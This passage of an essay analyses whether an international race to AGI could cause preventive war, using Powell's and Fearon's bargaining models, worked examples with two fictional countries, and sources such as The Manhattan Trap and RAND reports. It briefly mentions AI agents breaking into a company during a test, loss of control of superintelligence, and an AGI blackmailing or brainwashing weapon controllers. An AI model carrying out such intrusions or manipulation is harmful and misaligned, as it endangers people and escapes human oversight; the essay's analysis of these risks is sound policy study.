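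Belmar is safe in these cases because a war would hurt Ardia too. Even if Ardia were certain to win, it would rather leave Belmar a share d of the income than fight a war that destroys that share. At d = 0.5, Belmar can keep half the income even if it would be certain to lose a war.

But Belmar may get less than that maximum. When war destroys 30%, Belmar would accept as little as 0.21 a year once Ardia is stronger, because it could expect no more by fighting then. The two could settle anywhere from 0.21 to 0.51, but Belmar prefers peace today only if it expects at least 0.49. Ardia would have to give up nearly everything that the countries save by not fighting. Powell's condition therefore identifies the shifts that lead to war whatever Ardia can credibly offer. A smaller shift can still lead to war if Belmar expects Ardia to offer too little once it is stronger.

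Fearon makes the opposite assumption about who does well in the bargaining. In his model the rising state names its terms every year, and the other can only accept or fight. War is a single cost c to the declining state, and the rising state's chance of victory goes from p₁ to p₂. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For a patient state, the right-hand side is tiny. Suppose δ is 0.98, the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to only 55%, and war costs the declining state ten years of the entire disputed income. The left side is 0.039 and the right side 0.004, so the declining state still attacks. The cost of war hardly deters it because, if it waited, the rising state would use that same cost against it next year to demand more. Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse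 terms, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no need to attack now.

### What the calculation leaves out

The limit at half the income assumes that a later war would destroy as much as one today. Belmar would lose the protection this destruction gives it if a new technology let Ardia win quickly and almost without loss. If the later war destroys only a smaller fraction d′, the condition for patient countries becomes (1 − p)(1 − d) + (p + Δ)(1 − d′) > 1. If Ardia is certain to win next year without loss, it has no reason to leave Belmar anything. Belmar will then attack now even with only an even chance of winning a war that destroys 60% of the income, because an expected 20% of the income is better than nothing.

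The calculation also counts losing as getting nothing, which is too mild if Belmar's leaders expect their country to be destroyed. No share of income would make up for that, so the cost of war matters much less to them. Fear of destruction doesn't always favour an attack, since losing a war now could also destroy the country. If survival is all they care about and Ardia would win 30% of the time today, they should attack only if they think a stronger Ardia is more than 30% likely to destroy them. A government could easily think so if it were convinced that its rival would use any means against it, but not if it expected only to lose influence.

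A state's leaders also have interests of their own. Powell shows that they can choose a war that is bad for their country if winning would help them stay in office. Suppose the group in power keeps 80% of what the country gets, and the group out of power receives 20%. The rulers have an even chance of keeping office in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. If the country would win a war 70% of the time and war destroys a tenth of the prize, the rulers need a peaceful settlement worth 93% of the prize to do as well as they would by fighting. The other country will concede no more than 73%. Both groups at home would gain if the opposition could commit to looking after the rulers once they lost office, but nobody can hold it to that promise either.

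Staying armed also costs money, though most models of war treat it as free. In 1953, President Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to build a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter an attack, but that the expense, if it went on indefinitely, might drive the country to war or to some kind of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might be to start a war at the best moment. Powell shows that when states are patient, at least one side prefers war if it would destroy a smaller share of the two countries' resources than they spend on deterring each other, even if attacking brings no military advantage. For example, at least one would prefer a war that destroys 10% of their resources to spending 12% on deterrence every year. This can happen even if neither country is growing stronger.

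These calculations assume that both countries know each other's strength and intentions exactly. Powell made that assumption because he thought scholars relied too heavily on misjudgement to explain wars. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims did encourage Britain and France to make concessions in the 1930s, but Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way to accommodate him. Powell accepts that Hitler might not have forced a crisis over Poland in the spring of 1939 had he known that Britain would stand firm. He thinks better information would have changed the date of the war but probably not prevented it.

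### Striking first

A similar calculation shows when the advantage of striking first rules out a peaceful deal. Suppose that Ardia wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if Belmar does. Ardia will not accept a share below (p + f)(1 − d), and Belmar will not accept one below (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These add up to more than 1 when

2f(1 − d) > d.

Suppose the countries are evenly matched and are dividing an income of 1, a tenth of which war would destroy. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, each can expect 0.54 by attacking, and no division of the income gives both of them that much. If it raises the chance to only 55%, each can expect 0.495 by attacking, so both prefer an equal split to war.

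The formula is the earlier one with 2f in place of Δ. Powell explains that when Belmar negotiates instead of attacking, it gives Ardia the chance to strike first, which raises Ardia's probability of winning from p − f to p + f. By waiting, Belmar shifts power against itself by 2f.

The danger from shifting power adds to the danger from a first-strike advantage. If Belmar can strike first today and Ardia can strike first next year, patient countries can't avoid war when (Δ + 2f)(1 − d) is greater than d. In the earlier case, where war destroyed 30% of the income, the left side was 0.28, just below the limit of 0.3. If striking first improves a country's chances by only two percentage points, the left side rises to 0.308 and Belmar attacks.

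Fearon doubts that surprise alone has often been worth this much. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace for years while holding the same weapons, and the fear of losing the chance to attack first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of attacking first narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other disputes harder to settle.

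He also distinguishes between weapons that help an attacker win and weapons that only reduce the attacker's losses. Reducing those losses shrinks the range of peaceful settlements but doesn't create a commitment problem. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, might even discourage war among states that care mainly about surviving.

### Concessions that strengthen a rival

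A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon writes that they refused largely because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use his improved position to press for more.

Fearon later found that a dispute over valuable territory need not end in war, even though each concession weakens the side that makes it. If every small piece of land changes the military balance only slightly, the stronger side can take a little at a time, always stopping just short of what would make the other fight. War requires a piece that changes the balance sharply, such as a mountain pass.

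How sudden the shift must be to cause war again depends on who gains from the bargaining. Powell calculates that if the country giving up the pass can name the terms, patient states fight only if the pass changes the odds of victory by more than d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before. If the country receiving the pass names the terms, any jump in the odds is enough. A country that keeps more of the savings from peace will accept a larger loss of strength before it prefers to fight.

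### Arming in secret and growing slowly

Few rivals become 11 percentage points, let alone 40, more likely to win a war in a single year. In his 2004 article, Powell says the shifts caused by differences in economic growth look too small to start wars in this way, though he admits that realistic numbers are very hard to choose for such a simple model. Later writers have questioned where the shift comes from and how fast it has to be.

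Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm. If so, the rising state can choose not to rise. In the earlier case, war destroys 10% and Ardia's new weapons would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 70%. If Belmar can see the weapons programme in time, it will attack before the programme is finished, which leaves Ardia with 0.27 a year. If Ardia already gets, say, 0.3 a year at peace, it won't start the programme. If the weapons would add only five percentage points to Ardia's chance of winning, Belmar would lose more from a war than it would gain by preventing the shift. There is no war in either case, because the threat of attack either deters the programme or isn't worth carrying out.

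That depends on Belmar being able to see what Ardia is doing. If Ardia could finish the weapons in secret, it would be tempted to try, and Belmar knows this. Suppose Belmar gets 0.7 a year if Ardia isn't arming, at most 0.37 if it is, and 0.63 if Belmar attacks now. Attacking is then better once Belmar puts the chance of a secret programme above about 21%. But a government that attacked whenever it put the chance at 25% would be attacking an innocent country three times out of four. If war destroyed only 5% of the income, a suspicion of about 10% would be enough, so less destructive wars make such mistakes more likely.

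Debs and Monteiro conclude that a shift of this kind causes war only when there is also uncertainty. This conflicts with Powell's account less than it seems to, because Powell takes the coming shift as given and asks whether the two states can make a deal despite it. If a state can't stop its own growth, perhaps because its economy is expanding for ordinary commercial reasons, a threat won't prevent the shift, even if Belmar knows all about it.

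Colin Krainin (2017) argues in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow growth can be enough to cause war if it lasts. Suppose Ardia's chance of winning rises by five points a year for eight years, again from 30% to 70%, and war destroys 10%. No single year meets Powell's condition, because 0.05 × 0.9 is 0.045, less than the required 0.1.

But Ardia can wait eight years, after which it will be able to get 0.63 a year by fighting. If each country values income a year from now at 95% of the same income today, income that begins in eight years is worth about two thirds as much as the same income beginning today. Ardia is therefore sure of at least 42% of the total value of the income, even if it gives Belmar everything until then. That leaves Belmar at most 58%, which is less than the 63% it gets by attacking today. Belmar would also do worse by attacking a year later,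 because its chance of victory would fall from 70% to 65%, and even receiving all of that year's income wouldn't make up for the loss.

In this example, whether Belmar attacks depends on how patient it is. If it values next year's income at 90% of this year's instead of 95%, income that begins in eight years is worth only 43% as much as income that begins today. Ardia can then leave Belmar about 70% of the total, and Belmar has no reason to attack. A government that expects to lose office in three years might accept a slow decline that a more secure one would go to war to prevent.

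## How to tell the two explanations apart

A sceptic might say that the accident and the attack both happen because countries have no way to make binding commitments. If a court could make Ardia and Belmar finish their tests, neither would rush. If it could also hold Ardia to its promise not to exploit its new strength, Belmar would have no need to attack.

Powell warned that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if its cases share only the lack of binding promises, so he looked for what gives a country a reason to break a promise. In preventive wars, that reason is a large, rapid shift in power. A prisoner's dilemma needs no such shift, since two countries that always stay equally strong can still both rush to develop AI.

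### What patience does

The two problems also respond in opposite ways when countries care more about the future.

In the first game between Ardia and Belmar, each country got 7 points if both tested, 6 if both rushed and 9 if it rushed alone. Suppose they play that game every year indefinitely, and each tests until the other rushes, then rushes forever. A country that keeps testing gets 7 points every year, while a country that rushes first gets 9 once and 6 every year afterwards. A country is better off testing if it values next year's points more than two thirds as much as this year's.

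Now suppose that Ardia's chance of winning a war will rise from 40% to 80% next year, and that war destroys a tenth of the disputed income. Belmar can expect 0.54 a year by attacking now. If it waits, it gets at most the whole income this year and 0.28 a year after that. The table gives the totals for two values of δ, the value of next year's income relative to this year's.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
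|---|---|---|
| **A country keeps testing** | 14 | 70 |
| **It rushes alone once, then both rush** | 15 | 63 |
| **Belmar attacks now** | 1.08 | 5.40 |
| **Belmar waits and gets the most Ardia can promise** | 1.28 | 3.52 |

At δ = 0.5 both countries rush, but they can stay at peace. At δ = 0.9 they can both keep testing, but Belmar attacks. Powell's condition for an attack, rearranged, is

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

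Here d is 0.1. The left side is 0 at δ = 0.5 and 0.288 at δ = 0.9, and it passes 0.1 when δ is about 0.64.

A country that cheats on testing gains at once and loses later, so concern for the future discourages cheating. If Belmar waits, it also gains at once, from one generous year, and loses later, when Ardia is strong, so the same concern pushes it to attack.

Patience does less for safety in a race that ends when someone wins. In the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, nobody builds AGI in a given year with probability q, and otherwise the race ends. Until then, each country earns T a year if both test, R if both rush, and S if it rushes alone. Let G be the gain from rushing alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), and c the shared harm. If each country again threatens to rush forever once the other does, both keep testing when

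c + q(T − R)/(1 − q) > (1 − q)G + q(S − R).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating, which is the harm from a hurried AGI plus the higher income it would have had until AGI arrived. The right side is what it gains in the one year when it rushes alone. Suppose G = 16 and c = 10, which gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, and T = 5, R = 4 and S = 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.4, so both countries test. If the chance is 80%, the left side is 10.25 and the right side is 13.2. Both then rush because a country that cheats would probably win before the other could retaliate.

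In this example, the countries hold back only because rushing would bring retaliation. If each had to choose one pace and keep to it, both would rush however distant AGI was. Both would also rush if everyone knew the year in which the race would end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both rush then. Since they will rush in the last year anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter rushing the year before, and so on back to the start. Patience also makes the prize larger for A, because A counts all the later benefits of winning.

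Repetition may not help if the players can attack each other as well as rush. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma that leads them to sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeated play made the rivalry less stable, as did "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Cooperation started to look possible only when Root added shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

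### Two thought experiments

If everyone knew that advanced AI would do exactly what its developers intended and that nobody could misuse it, Ardia and Belmar might still skip their tests, but the tests would no longer matter. Belmar would still have the same reasons to attack, because its calculation doesn't include accidents.

Greater certainty that Ardia's AI is safe could even cause Belmar to attack. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the income. Patient countries then can't avoid war if Ardia's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Ardia's AI will either work, which raises that chance from 40% to 80%, or fail harmlessly. If it is 50% likely to work, the expected rise is 20 points, and the two countries can still settle. If research makes it 90% likely to work, the expected rise is 36 points, and Belmar attacks.

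Now suppose that AI is as dangerous as its critics fear but gives no military advantage, either directly or by making its owner richer. Then Δ is zero, so the left side of Powell's condition can't be positive and Belmar has no power shift to prevent. Companies would still compete for customers, and each would bear only part of the harm from an accident. It is less clear whether states would still race. Much of what a government hopes to gain from AGI is power over its rivals, and without that, what remains might be too little to justify the risk.

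### What each explanation predicts

| | Free-riding on safety | Shifting power |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | Every racer, including the leader | Usually the state that is behind, but sometimes a leader that expects to lose its lead |
| **When** | Throughout the race, especially if it is close | Before the rival's new strength arrives |
| **In what form** | Short tests, weak security, early releases | Sabotage, cyberattacks, missile strikes, war |
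| **If the gap widens** | Usually safer | More dangerous while the gap is still expected to grow |
| **If there are more rivals** | Usually more dangerous | Unclear |
| **If each knows more about the other** | Safer if racers can respond to cheating, otherwise possibly more dangerous | Fewer mistaken attacks, but no fewer attacks based on a correct forecast |

Both explanations can apply to the leader. Mueller points out, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a state which already has AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. Suppose Ardia has AGI and would win a war 80% of the time, but expects its chance to fall back to 40% next year, when Belmar finishes its own system. If war destroys only a tenth of the income, Ardia has the same reason to attack that Belmar had before. The side that expects to become weaker has this reason to attack, whether or not it is ahead today.

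Timing is probably the better clue. A developer that cuts corners to keep up will do so at every release, whereas a preventive attack must come before the rival can defend itself with the new system. If a laboratory announces that it is a year from a breakthrough, the free-riding explanation predicts that competing laboratories will shorten their tests, while the power-shift explanation predicts an attack on the laboratory that made the announcement.

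The cause of an incident may be hard to identify. If a data centre burns down, an outsider may not know whether its owner neglected the cooling system or a foreign agent tampered with it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap between teams makes the race safer, because a leader far in front can take more care and still win, although Stafford and colleagues showed that a team far behind may gamble. In Powell's model, an existing gap between countries hardly matters, because a country that has been weak for decades has already adjusted its demands. The danger comes when a gap is about to open.

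When there are more developers, each usually takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes. Powell's models have only two states, so they don't predict what a third would do. If Belmar attacks Ardia, the war also protects a third country, Corvia, so Belmar and Corvia may each free-ride by waiting for the other to attack. But with more threatened states, there are also more governments that might attack out of fear.

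### What better information does

The earlier models showed that how information about a rival affects safety depends on whether developers can use it to respond to cheating. They can in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, where a threat to retaliate does not deter cheating that nobody would notice. In a coordination game, each country needs to be confident that its rival is testing too.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume as Mueller that uncertainty is the main danger on the way to AGI. Governments that can't tell what their rivals have built will assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. She thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one if governments can track each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that openness is a kind of prisoner's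 dilemma, since a country that reveals its work to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage. Brundage, also in that volume, thinks speed is dangerous in its own right, partly because it leaves governments little time to handle a crisis.

Kreps makes a strong case that openness can prevent wars that start from a misjudgement. If Belmar wrongly suspects a secret weapons programme, seeing that there is none will stop the attack. But the war Powell describes happens when both countries know everything, so openness wouldn't prevent it.

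Better information could even cause a war, if the rival was optimistic enough to stay at peace without it. In the earlier example, an AI will either double Ardia's chance of winning or fail harmlessly, and war destroys a fifth of the income. If neither country knows which will happen and both put the chance of success at 50%, Belmar can stay at peace. If a test then shows both countries the answer, Belmar attacks whenever the system works, so the test raises the chance of war from zero to 50%. If they had instead put the chance of success at 75%, Belmar would have attacked without a test, and the test would prevent war in the one case in four where the system fails.

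### How each danger feeds the other

The two explanations are easiest to confuse when one danger causes the other. Suppose Ardia's strength isn't changing. Belmar receives 0.6 of the yearly income, would win a war 60% of the time, and expects war to destroy a tenth of the income, so fighting is worth 0.54 to Belmar and it prefers peace. Then Ardia prepares to switch on a system that Belmar's scientists think could destroy both countries. Ardia's scientists disagree and refuse to stop. If Belmar puts the chance of disaster above 10%, attacking becomes the better choice, even though power hasn't shifted.

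*The Manhattan Trap* quotes a proposal for this kind of attack from a 2023 article in *TIME* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a moratorium on AI development. Safety research would help here, because Belmar would have nothing to fear if the system were reliable. In the earlier example, where Belmar feared what a working system would do for Ardia's army, the same research led to the attack. To predict the effect of a safety breakthrough, one has to know whether Belmar fears an unreliable system or a stronger Ardian army.

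Fear of attack can also make an accident more likely. Suppose four months of testing would cut the risk of a ruinous accident from 20% to 5%, but Ardia thinks each extra month carries a 5% risk of an equally ruinous attack, or about 18.5% over the four months. Testing would then lower the risk of an accident by 15 percentage points but add a risk of attack of about 18.5%, so Ardia skips the tests, even if it has no interest in winning a race.

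In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A critic objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat probably won't slow anyone down, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can block the strike.

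Fear of attack can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on what provokes the attack. If Belmar will attack any serious AI project, Ardia is safer the sooner it finishes, but if Belmar will attack only a project that rushes, rushing becomes more dangerous. In Abraham and colleagues' one-time game, with a gain of 16 from rushing alone and a shared harm of 10, an expected harm from war of more than 6 for each country would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

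### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the connection between the dangers to argue against an American race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap* they accept, for the sake of argument, the race supporters' belief that superintelligence would determine who rules the world, and work out what else would follow.

Supporters of racing need two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The leap would have to be too sudden for rivals to keep up and large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Otherwise China might not try to build superintelligence, and the United States would have no rival to race against.

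If both premises are true, then China and Russia have good reason to stop an American project before it is finished. They might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping it wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack.

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then the United States has no reason to hurry.
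- It might hide the project. But the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But that requires a race so close that nobody has time to be careful.

Good security doesn't solve the problem either. It stops rivals from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but that gives them more reason to attack. The same premises also make an accident more likely and more serious. Losing control of a system that can overpower every army would be disastrous, and a sudden leap leaves its makers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work.

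Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the premise of decisive advantage, because a strike to disarm a nuclear power would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. His objection doesn't help supporters of a race for military dominance, because it removes the reason to win the race as well as the rival's reason to attack. They could better reply that an advantage can be worth having without being decisive. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a patient rival can accept a rise of 20 percentage points in America's chance of winning without attacking, and the United States might still race for those 20 points or for the economic gains. Katzke and Futerman accept that slower, more gradual progress might give nobody a decisive advantage, and their argument doesn't show that such a race would lead to war.

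Mueller's chapter suggests a problem with the premise about what governments want. China's leaders might fully understand AGI and still be content to let the Americans build it first, because they expect to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. This would be a fourth way to race without provoking an attack, since such a rival isn't ignorant, deceived or trying to win. An attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal. But an American president would take a large risk by assuming that China will stay content as the gap widens.

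*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Governments would also have poor intelligence about their rival's progress and no obvious moment to strike. These obstacles make a large preventive war less likely, though a desperate government might still try a smaller attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for what the RAND authors call a coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could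 prevent a race.

That low figure depends on racing alone being worth almost nothing. Another of their examples is less encouraging. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build, and inspections that could provide that much confidence would be much harder to arrange.

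If building also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous attack, the total risk from building would be 23.5%, and the United States would then do better to hold back. It would need to be only about 77% sure that China would hold back too. How persuasive a government finds the argument against racing therefore depends on how likely it thinks an attack is.

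## Would states fight over advanced AI?

Belmar's leaders order their attack because they think Ardia's AI will shift military power greatly and quickly, and they reach this view while there is still time to act. They also expect a stronger Ardia to dominate them, whatever it promises now, and they think fighting will harm them less than giving in. Real governments would have to believe much the same about AGI before they went to war over it.

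Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The paper uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter: the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, the costs of those attacks, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival once it is stronger.

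Powell's calculation includes the shift in power and the losses from fighting, but it assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. A strike on data centres might delay a rival by only a few months, so Burdette and Demelash treat the effectiveness of an attack as a separate variable. They think the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead.

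### How far AGI would shift power

Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a good reason to start a preventive war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between a country's size and its safety, because a weak state can use them to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AGI that made its owner vastly richer wouldn't change that.

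To overcome nuclear deterrence, a state with advanced AI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them after launch. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, despite the rival's decoys. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command network, but only temporarily, so a physical attack would have to follow. A missile shield would have to deal with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and the rival could get around it by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

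Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, because the side that cares more can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If he is right, AGI would add little to Ardia's chance of conquering a nuclear-armed Belmar, so Belmar would have little reason to fight to stop Ardia from building AGI.

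AGI could still matter in smaller wars. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first country to use AGI well in battle might seize territory of marginal importance. He also worries that China could use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would generally favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons would make them easier to find and hit.

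Early evidence on AI's military effects is thin, but it mostly fits this view. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (leaving decisions to commanders on the spot). These would change how armies fight, but none of them would disarm a nuclear power, and deception helps the side that is trying to hide.

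AI systems can also carry out real cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test in July. But a company's servers are a much easier target than a nuclear command network that has little connection to the outside world.

But Fearon allows that cutting off the network wouldn't help if an AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI could beat debate champions at persuasion, but turning a general against his country would be much harder.

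Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon differently, pointing out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's chapter contains a reply, which is that if AGI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to finish first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't help estimate how likely he is to be wrong.

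### How fast the shift would come, and how long it would last

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI could also speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think this has arguably begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building new AI systems. If progress became that fast, a state could fall as far behind its rival in a year as it normally would in a decade.

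New ideas take time to become weapons. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle arguments between departments and train soldiers. Fearon therefore suspects that the most important military effect of AGI will depend on which country first uses it to reform its arms industry, and he thinks that will depend more on the quality of a country's government than on its AI.

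The lead might not last either. A RAND report describes two views on whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. In the usual view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and the only question is how long this takes. In the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader stay ahead permanently. Neither view has been tested, because AGI does not exist yet.

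Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the lead matters more than who finishes first, and that America would not gain supremacy by building superintelligence a week before China. China might also copy or steal American systems. But it has less computing power, so it might not keep up even with the same models.

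*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a further doubt about the idea that the winner takes everything. A state that keeps control of its AGI can't necessarily use it safely for every political or military purpose, because other dangers, such as catastrophic misuse, can arise long after the system is finished. The paper shares two authors with the article by Rendall and colleagues.

The dangerous case for a laggard, then, is one in which AI improves within months, the armed forces adopt it almost as quickly, and rivals can't copy it. Clark similarly concludes from the RAND paper that governments may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military.

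### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government might attack because it believes otherwise. Mueller and Brundage both make this point in the same volume as Fearon's chapter. A leader who thinks a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear weapons may feel he has to strike first, even if the rival could never do it.

American leaders talk as if a great deal depends on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on the sale of advanced computer chips, and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would be odd if it believed that the first country to get superintelligence would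 dominate the other. Trump's remarks may mean only that he expects AI to bring wealth and prestige.

There is less evidence that Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in promoting this story. But Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are weak evidence, since a government planning an attack wouldn't announce its fears.

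Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government has no reason to attack. But if it were wrong, it might change its mind suddenly, when the American lead was already large and there was little time to think. Delaney expects China would notice if the shift in power took months or years. If it took weeks, China might find out too late to do anything, and if it took decades, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Spies could tell Beijing what an American system can do today, but predicting how it will affect the balance of power is much harder.

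Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes leaders more careless about losing control of AI. Belief in superintelligence could still spread, because China may feel forced to race if Americans keep telling it that a race is under way.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Aggressive advice in an exercise is much less serious than an order to attack, but it suggests that officials who believe in a first-mover advantage may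 also be too hurried to check whether they are right.

### Fear of domination

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that commitment problems make war a significant risk. Today a country that breaks a treaty can expect to lose trade and allies, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to fear those losses. Delaney thinks that a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage.

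In this argument, if the United States could guarantee that it would share the wealth from superintelligence and leave other governments alone, China would do much better to accept than to risk a nuclear war. But China can't rely on such a guarantee. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes tried to change governments that it thought were challenging its core interests.

Some Americans have also described plans that would alarm a Chinese reader. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued for using superintelligence to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Rendall and colleagues describe a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead and then negotiate from strength. They think his plan assumes that Washington could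 intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Neither man speaks for the American government, but a foreign intelligence service might take such statements seriously.

Delaney also considers why a country with a decisive advantage might not use it to dominate others. Even if the United States were certain to win a war with China, it might lose trade with China and divert resources from a booming economy, and it would risk its own cities if a few Chinese warheads survived. China might then be safe because an attack wouldn't be worth it, as Belmar was safe from a stronger Ardia when war would have destroyed enough of the income. However, this protects China from conquest more than from pressure, because the United States could still demand concessions that would hurt China less than a war.

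Delaney's figure of more than 50% is a personal judgement, and readers of the essay disagreed with it. One who had studied the question put the chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because a rival's nuclear weapons are so hard to neutralise. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product whose military uses would grow gradually and mostly out of sight, so rivals would see it more as a further step in military computing than as a new atomic bomb.

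### What an attack would cost

The strongest reason to expect peace is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop a seemingly harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

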